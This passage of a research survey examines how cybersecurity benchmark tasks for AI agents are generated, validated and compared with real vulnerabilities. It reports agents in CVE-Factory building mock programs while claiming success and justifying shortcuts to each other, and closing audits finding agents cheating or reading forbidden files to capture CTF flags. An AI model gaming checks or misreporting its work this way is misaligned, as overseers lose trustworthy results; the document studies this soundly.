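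A program search usually looks for one excellent result, while a benchmark needs many different tasks of suitable difficulty. So once a task is hard enough, it makes more sense to spend the remaining budget on another seed. GAVEL ran for 500 generations because it was meant to fill a large grid with different kinds of games, not to make any one game harder.

### What affects the number of generations

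An easy seed may not need more generations than a hard one, because difficulty can change abruptly. When Honarvar and colleagues chose seeds for Evolve-CTF, the models they tried either solved a challenge easily or almost never solved it. A single mutation might therefore turn an easy CTF challenge into one that no target model solves. AC/DC can correct for this by requesting an easier version when too few models solve a task.

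Stricter checks reject more candidates. TASTE tests each task by asking an agent to complete it using a shuffled list of the correct tool calls with some details missing. Keren and colleagues tried this on existing tasks whose quality was known. The agent completed only 75% of the valid airline tasks and 83% of the valid retail tasks, so a generator using this check would have to replace a fair number of good tasks. But the reported rates imply that the check let through only about two of the 17 faulty tasks.

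Checks can also remove the most original tasks. Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026) evolved Python problems in *InfoSynth* and found that the ones that passed filtering were less novel than the full set. They suggest that the model had more trouble writing correct solutions to unfamiliar problems. About three rounds of repair were typically ideal, but these rounds fix a single problem, so they don't count as generations.

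The choice of target models matters because a task only has to be hard for them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview had solved none of EvoProbe's 48 first-round challenges, but the strongest solver, GPT-5.6-Terra, captured the flag at least once in 39 of them. If Terra had been the filter, most of the challenges would probably have needed more work. However, stronger targets do not always require more generations. HARDEN used four generations for each of three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model and lowered accuracy by 21% to 25% on average for each. All three ran with reasoning mode off, so the result may not apply to models in normal use.

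Loss of diversity can make further generations nearly useless. MadEvolve divides its programs into five groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best members. In several early runs, all five groups converged on nearly identical programs, and the search made little further progress. Li and colleagues had to adjust how often the groups exchanged programs and how strongly the search favored the best programs so far. They found that trial runs of 30 to 50 generations were long enough to reveal the problem.

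AC/DC's tasks kept getting more varied, but later updates added less variety than early ones. In an experiment where new tasks had to be either harder or different, the system mostly made them harder until about generations 35 to 45, when the models reached the limits of their abilities. It then shifted towards different tasks. The diversity measure compares numerical representations of the tasks' text, so it may partly reflect differences in wording rather than in the skills required.

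Selecting for difficulty may reduce variety. Garg and colleagues found that asking only for harder versions of coding problems made the results less diverse and less novel, so InfoSynth also generates easier versions and versions of similar difficulty. It also uses problems that failed their checks as parents for the next round, but excludes them from the final benchmark. EvoProbe's two rounds are too few to show whether CTF challenges would become repetitive in a longer run.

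### When a high score rewards the wrong thing

One of MadEvolve's problems was to reconstruct how matter was distributed in the early universe. Sound waves left a pattern in that distribution, which astronomers use to measure distances, but gravity has since blurred it. MadEvolve tested each algorithm on a simulated universe, where the true distribution was known. The original score was the average match between the reconstruction and the true distribution across all scales, from small structures to very large ones.

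The search found algorithms that were slightly more accurate on small scales but much less accurate on large ones. In an invented example, an algorithm scores 0.9 on each of two large scales and 0.5 on each of eight small scales, for an average of 0.58. A new version scores 0.6 on all ten, which raises the average to 0.60 but loses much of the accuracy on the large scales, where most of the useful pattern lies. Li and colleagues call the resulting algorithms "scientifically useless despite achieving high fitness scores". They fixed the problem by adding a penalty for poor accuracy on large scales.

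A similar failure could occur in a security loop that scores tasks only on difficulty, though this is an inference and not a result measured in security. A difficulty score counts every failure equally, whether the agent missed a subtle flaw or ran out of time on routine work. EvoProbe gave its solvers 30 steps per attempt, so a challenge that required 40 simple steps would look as hard as one with a subtle vulnerability.

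The Evolve-CTF results suggest that a loop selecting for difficulty might favor obfuscation. Models solved the obfuscated versions least often, so the loop would have kept them, although their vulnerabilities were no subtler or more realistic than those in the original tasks.

EvoProbe's feedback is more informative than a single difficulty score because it records where solvers fail. In the first round, the models earned an average of 89% of the available points for initial exploration, but only 52% for exploiting the weakness and 42% for capturing the flag. However, the feedback directs the next round towards the mistakes of eight particular models. In one category, solvers had relied on untested assumptions about how a service communicated, so a second-round challenge required them to work out a hidden rule from samples. That challenge may be a good test of careful reasoning, but the feedback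 does not favor rules that resemble those in real software.

Removing broken tasks would not solve this problem. AC/DC discards tasks that no model can solve, and three expert reviewers judged 97.8% of a sample of 47 tasks correct. Keren and colleagues examined all 15 TASTE tasks that every tested model had failed and found none faulty. These results suggest that automatically generated tasks can be both hard and valid. But MadEvolve's useless algorithms also ran correctly, and they were useless because they were good at the wrong thing.

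MadEvolve's penalty worked because the researchers knew which scales mattered and could measure accuracy on them, but realism is harder to measure. HARDEN requires language models to judge whether each altered question is realistic, and Kumaran and colleagues compared this check with the majority view of human participants. The two agreed on 85% of the medical questions but only 52% of the finance questions. The participants also rejected 40% of the original finance questions, so it is unclear whether the language models or the people judged better.

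## SEC-bench, CyberGym and CyberFactory, which build tasks from reported vulnerabilities

SEC-bench, CyberGym and CyberFactory take vulnerabilities from public records and automate turning each record into a task. These vulnerabilities were found in real software, so researchers don't have to judge whether an invented one is realistic. None of the three is an evolutionary system, because none mutates its tasks.

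Reproducing reported vulnerabilities involves a lot of work to automate. A CVE entry is written mainly to tell administrators what to update, so it often lacks the vulnerable code, the setup and a working exploit. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian et al., 2025) cites an earlier project that took more than 3,600 hours to reproduce 368 vulnerabilities, or nearly ten hours each.

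### From a public record to a working task

*SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) started with 38,201 records from OSV, an open database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. Only 4,836 had enough documentation, and 898 of those included a report from a sanitizer. A sanitizer adds checks to a program and stops it with an error message when it misuses memory, for example by reading past the end of a list.

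Three language model agents then worked on the 898 candidates in turn. The first compiled the old version of the software and succeeded in 81.7% of cases. The second had to find or write a proof of concept, an input that triggers the vulnerability. It succeeded in only 39.4% of the cases it received, because many bug reports had no working example. The third separated the developers' repair from unrelated changes, or wrote a repair if it could not find one that worked, and succeeded in 69.2% of those that remained. About 22% of the candidates passed all three stages, which left 200 tasks from 29 projects. These were about 0.5% of the original records and cost an average of $0.87 each.

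People still had to check the output. Some bug reports contained the developers' repair, which the researchers removed because it would have given away the answer. Their scripts also found 17 tasks in which the repair or the proof of concept did not work properly, and the researchers corrected these by choosing a different version of the software.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) avoids SEC-bench's hardest step by taking vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, which already includes the inputs that trigger them. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that runs open-source programs on huge numbers of random inputs and records the ones that cause a crash. It also records the day a crash stops happening. Wang, Shi and colleagues used binary search to find the exact repair among that day's changes, repeatedly testing the middle version and keeping the half that had to contain the repair.

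GPT-4.1 then turned the developers' note on each fix into a description of the vulnerability. It also removed cases where the note was uninformative or covered several problems. The precision of this filter was 96% in a human check of 300 cases. The researchers reran every triggering input and removed near-duplicates. The final benchmark has 1,507 tasks from 188 projects. Of the tasks, 1,368 came from ARVO, which also supplied SeCodePLT's C and C++ seeds, and the researchers gathered 139 newer ones themselves.

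*CyberFactory* (Yang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) builds tasks mainly for training. It draws on ARVO, OSS-Fuzz and ordinary CVE entries. It keeps only the CVE entries with a CWE category and uses the list of affected versions to find the repair. The paper does not report the number of candidates or the number of tasks produced, so the share of candidates that became tasks is unknown.

Unlike the other two systems, CyberFactory also drops tasks that models can already solve directly. This single round of selection for difficulty can favor broken tasks. The risk is smaller in training than in a benchmark because Yang and colleagues train only on successful attempts, and an unsolvable task produces none.

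The resulting model, OpenAegis, solved 58.1% of CyberGym's tasks, compared with 29.6% for its base model. But CyberFactory and CyberGym both draw on ARVO and OSS-Fuzz, and Yang and colleagues don't describe removing CyberGym's vulnerabilities from the training data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on the same vulnerabilities.

### Confirming a vulnerability against its official fix

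All three systems check that an input crashes the program before the official fix but not after it. The program's developers wrote the vulnerable version and usually the repair, so the check is much more independent than in AutoBaxBuilder, where the model that writes the attack also creates the second version. SEC-bench is a partial exception because its third agent sometimes writes the repair, although two researchers compared these repairs with the official ones.

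Official repairs can also be incomplete. When Wang and colleagues tested agents on CyberGym, 759 of their inputs crashed the repaired version. Some of these crashes happened because 18 official repairs had not fully fixed the flaw. An agent that triggered the original flaw by a route the repair had missed would have failed the check, even though it had done what the task asked. The researchers corrected these tasks by using the first version in which the flaw was gone. Other crashes came from different flaws, including nine that nobody had reported.

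The paired check also assumes that the program being tested is the one in the report. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Factory*, found that this assumption often fails when agents build the tasks. Their system attempted 554 recent CVEs and reported success on 499, meaning its tests detected the vulnerability before the repair but not after. Human reviewers rejected 187 of these. In 94 cases, the agents had written a mock program instead of using the real software, which was unavailable in 42 of those cases. Other tests searched the code for suspicious text without running an attack. After review, 312 of the 554 candidates, or 56%, remained.

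The agents had often justified these shortcuts by telling each other that the real program was too complex. Luo and colleagues later gave a model judge stricter instructions, including one to ignore such explanations, and the judge agreed with human reviewers on all 500 CVEs in a test. CyberFactory uses CVE-Factory's method for its repair tasks, but Yang and colleagues do not describe any human inspection of the results.

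### What CyberGym-E2E adds

CyberGym's main task gives the agent a description of the vulnerability and asks for an input that triggers it. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, June 2026) withholds the description and requires the agent to find, demonstrate and repair a vulnerability. Unlike SEC-bench, it also runs the project developers' own tests on the repaired program, because a repair that stops the crash might break something else.

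The extra tests removed many candidates. The first filter, similar to CyberGym's, discarded about half and left roughly 1,400. About 1,200 of those built correctly and behaved as expected before and after the official repair. Agents could run suitable developer tests for about 800, and human experts rejected about a quarter of these, leaving 615 tasks. The researchers have since expanded the benchmark to 920 tasks from 139 projects.

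GPT-5.4 repaired 87.1% of the vulnerabilities when it received the triggering input and the crash report. When it had to find a vulnerability itself, it succeeded in 65.9% of cases, but its repair also stopped the recorded crash in only 22.2% of all cases, so about two thirds of its successes apparently involved a different flaw from the one in the public record.

Shi and colleagues reasonably count these as successes, since the agent did find and repair a real vulnerability. But the recorded vulnerability then no longer determines how hard the task is. If the project has several flaws, the agent needs to find and repair only the easiest one.

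A small fraction of the repairs that passed every stage, including the developers' tests, added a safeguard where the program crashed but left the underlying defect in place.

### Rebuilt CTF challenges and checked exercises

CTF-Dojo automates the setup of existing puzzles, which saves labor but doesn't make the vulnerabilities more realistic. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, took 658 challenges from the archive of pwn.college, a teaching site run by Arizona State University. A language model wrote the files needed to run each challenge in a container, an isolated environment with its own software. This took half a second per challenge on average, compared with up to an hour for an expert.

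Of the 658 challenges, 650 passed the automatic checks in all three runs. The checks established only that the container started and its services responded, and did not run a reference solution. The researchers tested a tenth of the challenges by hand. Two models captured the flag in 274 of the 658 challenges, and the other 384 could be hard or broken.

Some evidence suggests that broken setups were part of the problem. When Zhuo and colleagues varied details such as file locations and network ports between attempts, DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved 217 challenges in four attempts, compared with 156 when the setup stayed the same. They suggest that a new setup sometimes avoided a configuration error that had made the flag unreachable.

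*ScenarioForge* (Acosta, Kotal and Piplai, 2026) checks more of what it builds. It creates exercises in which a participant moves through a small simulated network and completes a series of linked challenges. The system treats whatever the language model writes as a proposal and accepts a component only if it matches an entry in a catalog of working parts. It then starts the whole network and checks that the services run, the necessary files are present, and permitted connections work while forbidden ones fail.

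The catalog includes 294 vulnerable environments from the public collection Vulhub, 242 of which correspond to CVEs. It also has 85 programs that generate other kinds of challenge, such as a hidden password in a document. Acosta and colleagues built 226 exercises with 867 steps, and all 226 passed.

A perfect pass rate is less surprising when every part comes from a tested catalog, and it does not show that every challenge is solvable. The system automatically tries the solutions to some generated challenges. For the vulnerable services, which account for 457 of the steps, it confirms that the services are running and that the conditions for an exploit are present, but it does not exploit them.

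A separate experiment supports accepting a design only after it has run. ScenarioForge turned 50 written requests into networks, once with the open model Qwen3.8 and once with GPT-5.6. All 100 designs loaded correctly, but only 46 of the 50 from Qwen3.8 and 47 of the 50 from GPT-5.6 passed the checks the first time they ran. Most of the failures came from software that was incompatible with the computer's processor.

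### Whether models remember the vulnerabilities

Public records carry a risk of contamination, which researchers usually test for by comparing a model's success on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after its training data ended. CyberGym and CyberGym-E2E give these results:

| Benchmark | Model | Disclosed before cutoff | Disclosed after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% | 12.5% |
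| CyberGym | GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| CyberGym | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| CyberGym-E2E | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| CyberGym-E2E | GPT-5.2 | 21.7% | 13.0% |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and both teams conclude that memory has little effect. For some models, the evidence is too weak to support this conclusion. GPT-4.1 solved only 8 of the 142 newer tasks, and a rough 95% interval for its decline runs from about zero to 8 percentage points, so the data are consistent with either no effect or a large one. SEC-bench's comparison used just 15 older and 15 newer vulnerabilities, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

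Luo and colleagues found a clearer pattern on LiveCVEBench, a set of 190 repair tasks built with CVE-Factory. Nearly every model did worse on CVEs published after the model's release. They attribute the advantage on older CVEs mainly to familiarity with the software rather than memory of the exact repair. Qwen3-Coder, for example, made its first successful edit after an average of 6.4 steps on older CVEs and 10.3 on newer ones. If they are right, disguising the recorded flaw would not remove the advantage, because the model would still be familiar with the project.

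New reports can replace old ones, but slowly. The 139 vulnerabilities that Wang and colleagues added to CyberGym cover just under nine months, or about 16 a month. They also waited at least three months after each repair before including the vulnerability, to protect users who had not updated. A model trained during those months could have seen the vulnerability's record before the task existed.

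### Which vulnerabilities become tasks

The public CVE list gained 7,152 entries in December 2025, according to Luo and colleagues, but many involve commercial software or special hardware, or give too little detail to reproduce. Ullah and colleagues reproduced 428 of 841 recent CVEs with their system, CVE-GENIE. Because some kinds of vulnerability are harder to reproduce than others, the ones that can be turned into tasks are not a random sample of those reported.

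The strongest bias comes from how these benchmarks confirm vulnerabilities. SEC-bench, CyberGym and CyberGym-E2E all depend on sanitizers, so they consist mainly of memory errors in C and C++ programs. Wang and colleagues cite industry reports in which such errors account for more than 70% of severe vulnerabilities. But a sanitizer does not detect when a website shows one customer another customer's data, because the program keeps running normally. High scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of skill at finding such flaws.

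OSS-Fuzz adds a further bias because its records contain only flaws that automated testing triggered. The projects also tend to be programs that read structured files, such as images and documents. In CyberGym-E2E, three projects supply a quarter of the tasks. SEC-bench is more concentrated, with 132 of its 200 tasks coming from five projects.

SEC-bench's concentration is partly due to which vulnerabilities its agents could reproduce. The programming language PHP supplied 48 of the 898 candidates but only two of the final tasks. Its code is large and complicated, and the agents rarely found a working input. SEC-bench therefore underrepresents difficult software, whereas CyberFactory's filter favors harder tasks by removing those that models solve easily.

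Using CVE entries instead of sanitizer reports gives much wider coverage. CVE-GENIE's 428 reproductions span 141 CWE categories and 22 programming languages. Some bias remains, however. CVE-Factory succeeded with 65.3% of the JavaScript cases but 46.1% of those involving shell scripts, which depend more on the surrounding system. *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (2026) criticizes existing systems for usually putting every CVE through the same workflow, which may partly explain why some types drop out.

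Within their narrower field, the benchmarks seem to measure a useful skill. Wang and colleagues asked two models to search the latest versions of 431 open-source projects for unknown vulnerabilities. GPT-5, which had the higher CyberGym score, found 22, and GPT-4.1 found 7. This is direct evidence of construct validity, but it comes from only two models and the same kind of software as the benchmark.

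A fixed benchmark can also become less representative over the years as real software changes, even if its tasks started as accurate copies of real vulnerabilities and nobody has mutated them. For example, about 10% of LiveCVEBench's tasks involve AI tools, a category that Luo and colleagues found missing from earlier benchmarks.

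## Artificial and real vulnerabilities compared

The most direct way to measure drift would be to evolve security tasks for many generations and compare each generation with flaws from real software. The nearest evidence comes from researchers who tested tools or models on both artificial and real vulnerabilities. A program inserted some of the artificial vulnerabilities, people planted others by hand, and language models wrote the rest, but none came from an evolutionary search.

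An artificial vulnerability can be unrealistic in at least four ways. Its type of weakness may be rare in real software. The surrounding code may be much simpler than a real project, or may reveal where the flaw is. The flaw may be less subtle than a real one. Exploiting it may take one step where a real attack would take several. A task can be realistic in one of these ways and unrealistic in another, so it matters which of them a study tests.

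### Inserting bugs to test bug-finding tools

Researchers inserted bugs automatically long before language models could write them, because they had too few fresh examples for testing programs that search for vulnerabilities. *LAVA* (Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues, 2016) reports that an earlier team needed about six months to assemble 14 well-documented real bugs. Published bugs also became less useful as tests, because developers could tune their tools to find them.

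LAVA adds bugs to C programs. It runs a program on a sample input and looks for parts of the input that the program reads but hardly uses. It then adds code that, later in the run, misuses memory if one of those parts equals a particular number. Each bug therefore comes with an input that triggers it, and ordinary inputs almost never trigger it. Inserting a bug into a 13,000-line program took about 15 seconds, and the researchers inserted thousands of bugs into eight real programs.

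Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues argued that these bugs were realistic because they were deep inside real programs and real inputs triggered them, but this is a claim about the surrounding code. The bugs were all memory errors, so they covered few types of weakness, and they all had the same kind of trigger. They did seem hard to find at first. According to NYU Tandon's *Building a Better Computer Bug Finder*, many popular tools detected only 2% of them.

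### Why inserted bugs were easier to find

Five years later, *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021) tested eight fuzzers on 20 targets with artificial bugs, most of which LAVA had inserted. Fuzzers are tools that search for crashes, as OSS-Fuzz does. The tests used 733,000 hours of processor time.

The programs also contained at least 50 real bugs that people had already reported. The fuzzers found many of the artificial bugs and none of the real ones.

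This result is less conclusive than it sounds because the fuzzers had little or no chance of detecting many of the real bugs, however easy they were. Most of the real bugs would have gone unnoticed without a sanitizer, which the researchers had left off because LAVA's bugs crash a program without one. Another 17, in the network tool tcpdump, could appear only if the program started with different options.

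The locations of the bugs are better evidence. Bundt and colleagues defined a program's main path as the code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. They counted the steps from this path to each bug, where a step is a move from one block of code to the next. In the three programs with known real bugs, 172 of the 204 inserted bugs were at most one step away. The real bugs were often much further away. In the database program SQLite, the inputs that trigger known bugs pass through 10,454 blocks of code, and fuzzers never reached about a third of those blocks.

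LAVA places its bugs near easily reached code because it must guarantee that they can be triggered, and it can only do so along a path that a sample input already takes. AutoBaxBuilder's paired check may have a similar side effect, since it favors weaknesses that a model can easily demonstrate.

However, the real bugs were not a representative sample of the mistakes programmers make. Other people had tested these programs for years and had presumably removed the bugs that were easy to reach, so the study compared new artificial bugs with real ones that had survived testing. This is reasonable for predicting whether a tool will find new bugs in well-tested software, but it may exaggerate the difference between artificial and real bugs in less-tested software.

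The triggers were also unrealistic. A typical trigger was a four-byte number, which has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a fuzzer that guesses at random will rarely find it. The widely used fuzzer AFL found 15 of 861 inserted bugs in one set of experiments. When the researchers gave it a list of the numbers that appear in each program's code, it found 655, because the list usually contained the trigger. Real bugs more often depend on calculations that involve several parts of the input.

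An attempt to make the triggers more complicated was only partly successful. Some newer bugs required three parts of the input to satisfy an equation such as

xy − z = C

where C is a fixed number. Several fuzzers solved the equations by setting some of the unknowns to 0 or 1. If x is 0, for example, only z remains to be found, and the bug is about as simple as before.

### Planted and real flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

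The US defense research agency DARPA ran a larger test, the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that use language models to find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source C and Java software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, an analysis of the final, that the organizers made most of the artificial vulnerabilities by hand and modeled them on past flaws. A few of the competition's vulnerabilities were real flaws that the organizers had come across while preparing it.

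At the semifinal, DARPA (2024) reported, the systems found 22 artificial vulnerabilities and repaired 15 of them. They also found one real bug. The final took place the next year, with seven systems running for about 143 hours. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these results:

| | Artificial | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Total present | 63 | Unknown |
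| Found | 54 | 18 |
| Repaired | 43 | 11 |

The systems found 86% of the artificial vulnerabilities, up from 37% at the semifinal. No equivalent figure exists for the real ones because nobody knows how many the software contained. The main attraction of artificial vulnerabilities is that a tester who plants them can count how many the systems miss.

The repair rates are easier to compare. The systems repaired 80% of the artificial vulnerabilities they found and 61% of the real ones. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 distinct real vulnerabilities, of which the systems had repaired 12 (48%). Real flaws may therefore have been harder to repair, but the numbers are small and the groups differed in other ways. For example, Java accounted for 12 of the 18 real vulnerabilities in DARPA's count but only 23 of the 63 artificial ones. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the systems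 repaired 11 of the 12 real flaws in Java and none of the six in C.

Many of the artificial flaws were easy to find. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers, without language models, on the parts of the software that contained them. The fuzzers found 30 of the 40 flaws in C and 4 of the 23 in Java. The organizers had made some of these easy on purpose, to test whether systems could repair flaws and recognize duplicates. A few were very artificial "CTF-style backdoors" that contained the word "flag", and a system could repair them by deleting them.

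Some challenges also narrowed the search. Nearly half of the artificial flaws were in challenges that showed the system a recent change to the software and asked it to look for problems there. Changes with a planted flaw were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, while those without one ranged from about 3,200 to more than a million lines, so length alone was a strong clue. The task was realistic, since developers do review recent changes. But 15 of the 22 artificial flaws that the teams found and the fuzzers missed were in these challenges, and finding them is weaker evidence that a system could find a similar flaw in a whole project.

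### Repairing altered copies of real vulnerabilities

In a smaller study, *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, Garg and Degiovanni (2025) compared 15 real Java vulnerabilities with artificial versions of the same flaws, keeping the type of weakness and the surrounding code almost constant.

The artificial versions came from an earlier project, in which CodeBERT, a small language model trained on code, made thousands of changes to functions that developers had repaired. Researchers then ran the tests that had exposed the original vulnerabilities. Only about 4% of the altered functions failed exactly as the original had, with the same error message. This left 41 artificial cases for the 15 real vulnerabilities.

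In one case, the developers had added a check to stop a web address from leading outside a permitted folder. CodeBERT changed the check to examine the name of a setting instead of the address, so the function still appeared to have a safeguard, but it no longer worked.

Garg and Degiovanni asked 14 language models to repair each vulnerable function, giving each model the same instructions and one attempt per function. They counted a repair as successful if the program compiled and passed the tests.

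| Model | Real repaired, of 15 | Artificial repaired, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8x7B | 7 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 32B | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6 | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-4 0613 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 2 |
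| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 2 |
| At least one model | 8 | 10 |

At least one model repaired 53% of the real vulnerabilities, compared with 24% of the artificial ones. A difference this large would arise by chance between 5% and 6% of the time even if all 56 cases were independent, and they are not, because many of the artificial cases are variants of the same flaw.

Variants of three real vulnerabilities make up 23 of the 41 artificial cases, and no model repaired any of these variants or the three originals. Among the rest, at least one model repaired 8 of the 12 real vulnerabilities (67%) and 10 of the 18 artificial ones (56%). Most of the gap was therefore due to three difficult flaws with many variants. However, the average model still repaired more of the remaining real vulnerabilities (about 42%) than of the remaining artificial ones (about 17%).

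Garg and Degiovanni conclude that models have trouble generalizing beyond familiar vulnerability patterns. Memorization is a plausible explanation, since most of the real vulnerabilities have CVE numbers from 2013 to 2019 and their official fixes are public. Another possible explanation is that a safeguard that looks right but does nothing is harder to notice than a missing one. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the models it tested are now old.

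Some bad repairs may also have passed the tests. When Zhang and colleagues used the coding agent Claude Code to repair the artificial flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, reviewers rejected 20 of the 53 repairs that had passed every automatic check.

Still, the study is a counterexample to the idea that artificial vulnerabilities are always easier. Its strict check on drift required a mutated function to fail in the same way as the original. This kept the artificial cases close to real flaws but eliminated about 96% of the candidates.

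### Clues to a vulnerability's origin

A model may also recognize vulnerable code by features unrelated to security, such as the habits of whoever wrote the examples. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors, which are models trained to classify a single function as vulnerable or safe. Its benchmark, BenchVul, has 50 vulnerable functions and 50 repaired ones for each of 25 dangerous weakness types.

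They used real examples where they could and generated the rest with language models in four roles. The first role invented an application and a way to attack it, and the second wrote a vulnerable function. The third found and repaired the flaw, and the fourth checked that the intended weakness was present in the original function and gone from the repaired one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated the examples, and GPT-4o checked them.

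One researcher then reviewed every pair of functions. Seven others judged random samples and found 253 of 275 pairs correct, or 92%. The samples came from the whole benchmark, so this figure does not measure how many of the generated pairs were correct. The reviewers relied on reading the code, whereas SeCodePLT and AutoBaxBuilder run attacks on both versions.

Detectors often did much worse on BenchVul than on data from the collection they had trained on. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, since half of the functions are vulnerable. The table shows results for one detector, UniXcoder, after training on four collections.

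| Training collection | Accuracy on the same collection | Accuracy on BenchVul |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 77.6% | 51.9% |
| CVEfixes | 71.3% | 60.7% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 59.5% | 52.3% |
| TitanVul | 58.4% | 76.7% |

All four collections come from real software, so the declines don't measure the difference between artificial and real vulnerabilities. Incorrect labels are a more likely cause. Earlier studies had judged only 25% of BigVul's examples valid, and detectors generally did better on BenchVul when trained on cleaner data. Li and colleagues built TitanVul by using language models to filter the existing collections.

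The collections also contain different mixes of weaknesses. BigVul contains mainly memory errors, for example, while others focus on web applications. A detector can therefore do well on real vulnerabilities from one collection and little better than chance on those from another.

Adding 2,500 generated vulnerabilities to TitanVul raised UniXcoder's accuracy on BenchVul from 76.7% to 87.4%. The same generator had also written part of the test, so the gain may not show that generated examples teach real security skills. For passwords written directly into code, accuracy rose from 60% to 83%. Researchers had only 21 real examples of this weakness, so at least 29 of its 50 vulnerable test functions must have been artificial. The detector may have learned more about the weakness or about how Claude 3.7 Sonnet tends to write it. Separate scores for the real and generated functions would help show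 which.

Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single Bugs*, warn of a similar problem when a model adds weaknesses to existing code. They had Qwen2.5-32B rewrite real source files to contain one, three, five or nine weaknesses, then asked five models to name them all. With nine weaknesses per file instead of one, the share that Llama 3.3 70B found fell from 94% to 46% in C but rose from 51% to 59% in Python.

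They acknowledge that inserted flaws may leave artifacts such as "sudden style changes", which a model could use as clues. They did not measure how often this happened, but one result is consistent with it. In 78 of the 80 combinations of model, language and number of flaws, at least 97% of the weaknesses the models named had been inserted. Such a low rate of false alarms would be surprising in an ordinary security review, although it could have other causes.

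Pushkar and colleagues also assumed that the original files were free of vulnerabilities, and they describe no tests to confirm that the inserted ones worked. If Qwen added only six of the nine requested flaws, a model that found all six would appear to have missed three. Some of the decline when more flaws were requested could therefore come from failed insertions. Mistral's figures for Python are also identical to its figures for C, which seems to be a copying error.

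### What each comparison tests

| Comparison | Source of the artificial flaws | Skill | Kind of realism it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundt and colleagues | Mostly a program | Finding flaws | Surrounding code and subtlety of the trigger |
| AI Cyber Challenge | People | Finding and repairing flaws | Surrounding code and subtlety, mixed together |
| Garg and Degiovanni | A small language model | Repairing flaws | Subtlety |
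| Li and colleagues | A language model, for part of the test | Detecting flaws | Mainly weakness type |
| Pushkar and colleagues | A language model | Detecting flaws | None directly, as it has no real flaws for comparison |

None of these studies varies the number of steps in an attack. One of Pushkar and colleagues' files contains nine separate weaknesses, and a model can report each without using the others. The AI Cyber Challenge required systems to find, demonstrate and repair a flaw, but not to combine several flaws to break into a network.

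The results also suggest that "realistic" is too broad a description of a task. LAVA's bugs were in real programs but had contrived triggers and were close to easily reached code. The altered Java functions kept the original type of weakness and most of the original code, yet were harder for models to repair. A loop that evolves security tasks could introduce any of these differences, and a single realism score might not reveal them.

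### Whether artificial tasks can still rank models

A test can be useful for comparing models even if it does not predict real performance exactly. Suppose one model finds 80% of the artificial flaws and 8% of the real ones, while another finds 60% and 6%. The artificial scores are ten times the real ones, but they rank the models in the right order. This works if the abilities that separate the models on artificial tasks also matter on real ones.

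Bundt and colleagues criticize artificial bugs but defend them partly on these grounds, considering them a low-effort way to compare tools and reveal particular strengths and weaknesses. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2023) describes a related idea that software testers have long relied on. They expect a set of tests that misses artificial bugs to miss real ones too. This does not imply that a tool which finds artificial bugs will also find real ones.

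There is some evidence that model rankings can stay the same when the tests change. For example, AutoBaxBuilder's generated functional tests ranked models in the same order as the experts' tests, although both sets of tests used invented applications.

A fuzzer's success on artificial bugs can be a poor guide to how well it finds real ones. In Bundt and colleagues' experiments, the fuzzer QSYM found the most bugs in 10 of 16 test programs. QSYM can work out which input would satisfy a condition in the code, which makes it ideal for finding LAVA's triggers. *Industrial Oriented Evaluation of Fuzzing Techniques* (2021) reports that QSYM detected 82 times more artificial bugs than AFL in a set made with LAVA, but only 26% of the real bugs in a Google test suite.

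In the Java repair study, the Spearman correlation between the language models' rankings on real and artificial vulnerabilities is about 0.44, calculated from the scores in the table. Mistral 8x7B and DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 32B repaired the most artificial vulnerabilities and were at or near the top on the real ones. But six of the other models tied with five real repairs each, and with only 14 models, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

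The AI Cyber Challenge is even less informative about rankings, because reliability affected the scores so much. The winning system earned 392.8 points and the runner-up 219.4, but the runner-up and the third-placed system had both stopped working long before the end. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

A better test would give the same models artificial tasks and newly reported vulnerabilities of the same types, then compare how the models rank on each. CyberGym reports a similar check, a search for unknown flaws, but it involved only two models and a benchmark of real vulnerabilities. An artificial benchmark would need its own comparison, with enough models to show whether their ranking also holds on real vulnerabilities.

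## Audits of what a captured flag proves

Ranking models on artificial or real vulnerabilities only makes sense if the scores reflect the skill being tested. In a CTF challenge, an agent earns the same point whether it gets the flag by exploiting the target, finding a published solution, remembering one from its training data, or reading a file it should not have been able to access.

In 2026, two teams reviewed the full records of agents' attempts to see how the agents had reached each flag. One found signs of cheating in 37.1% of successes, and the other found that 16.2% of captured flags lacked adequate support.

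### Passing and solving

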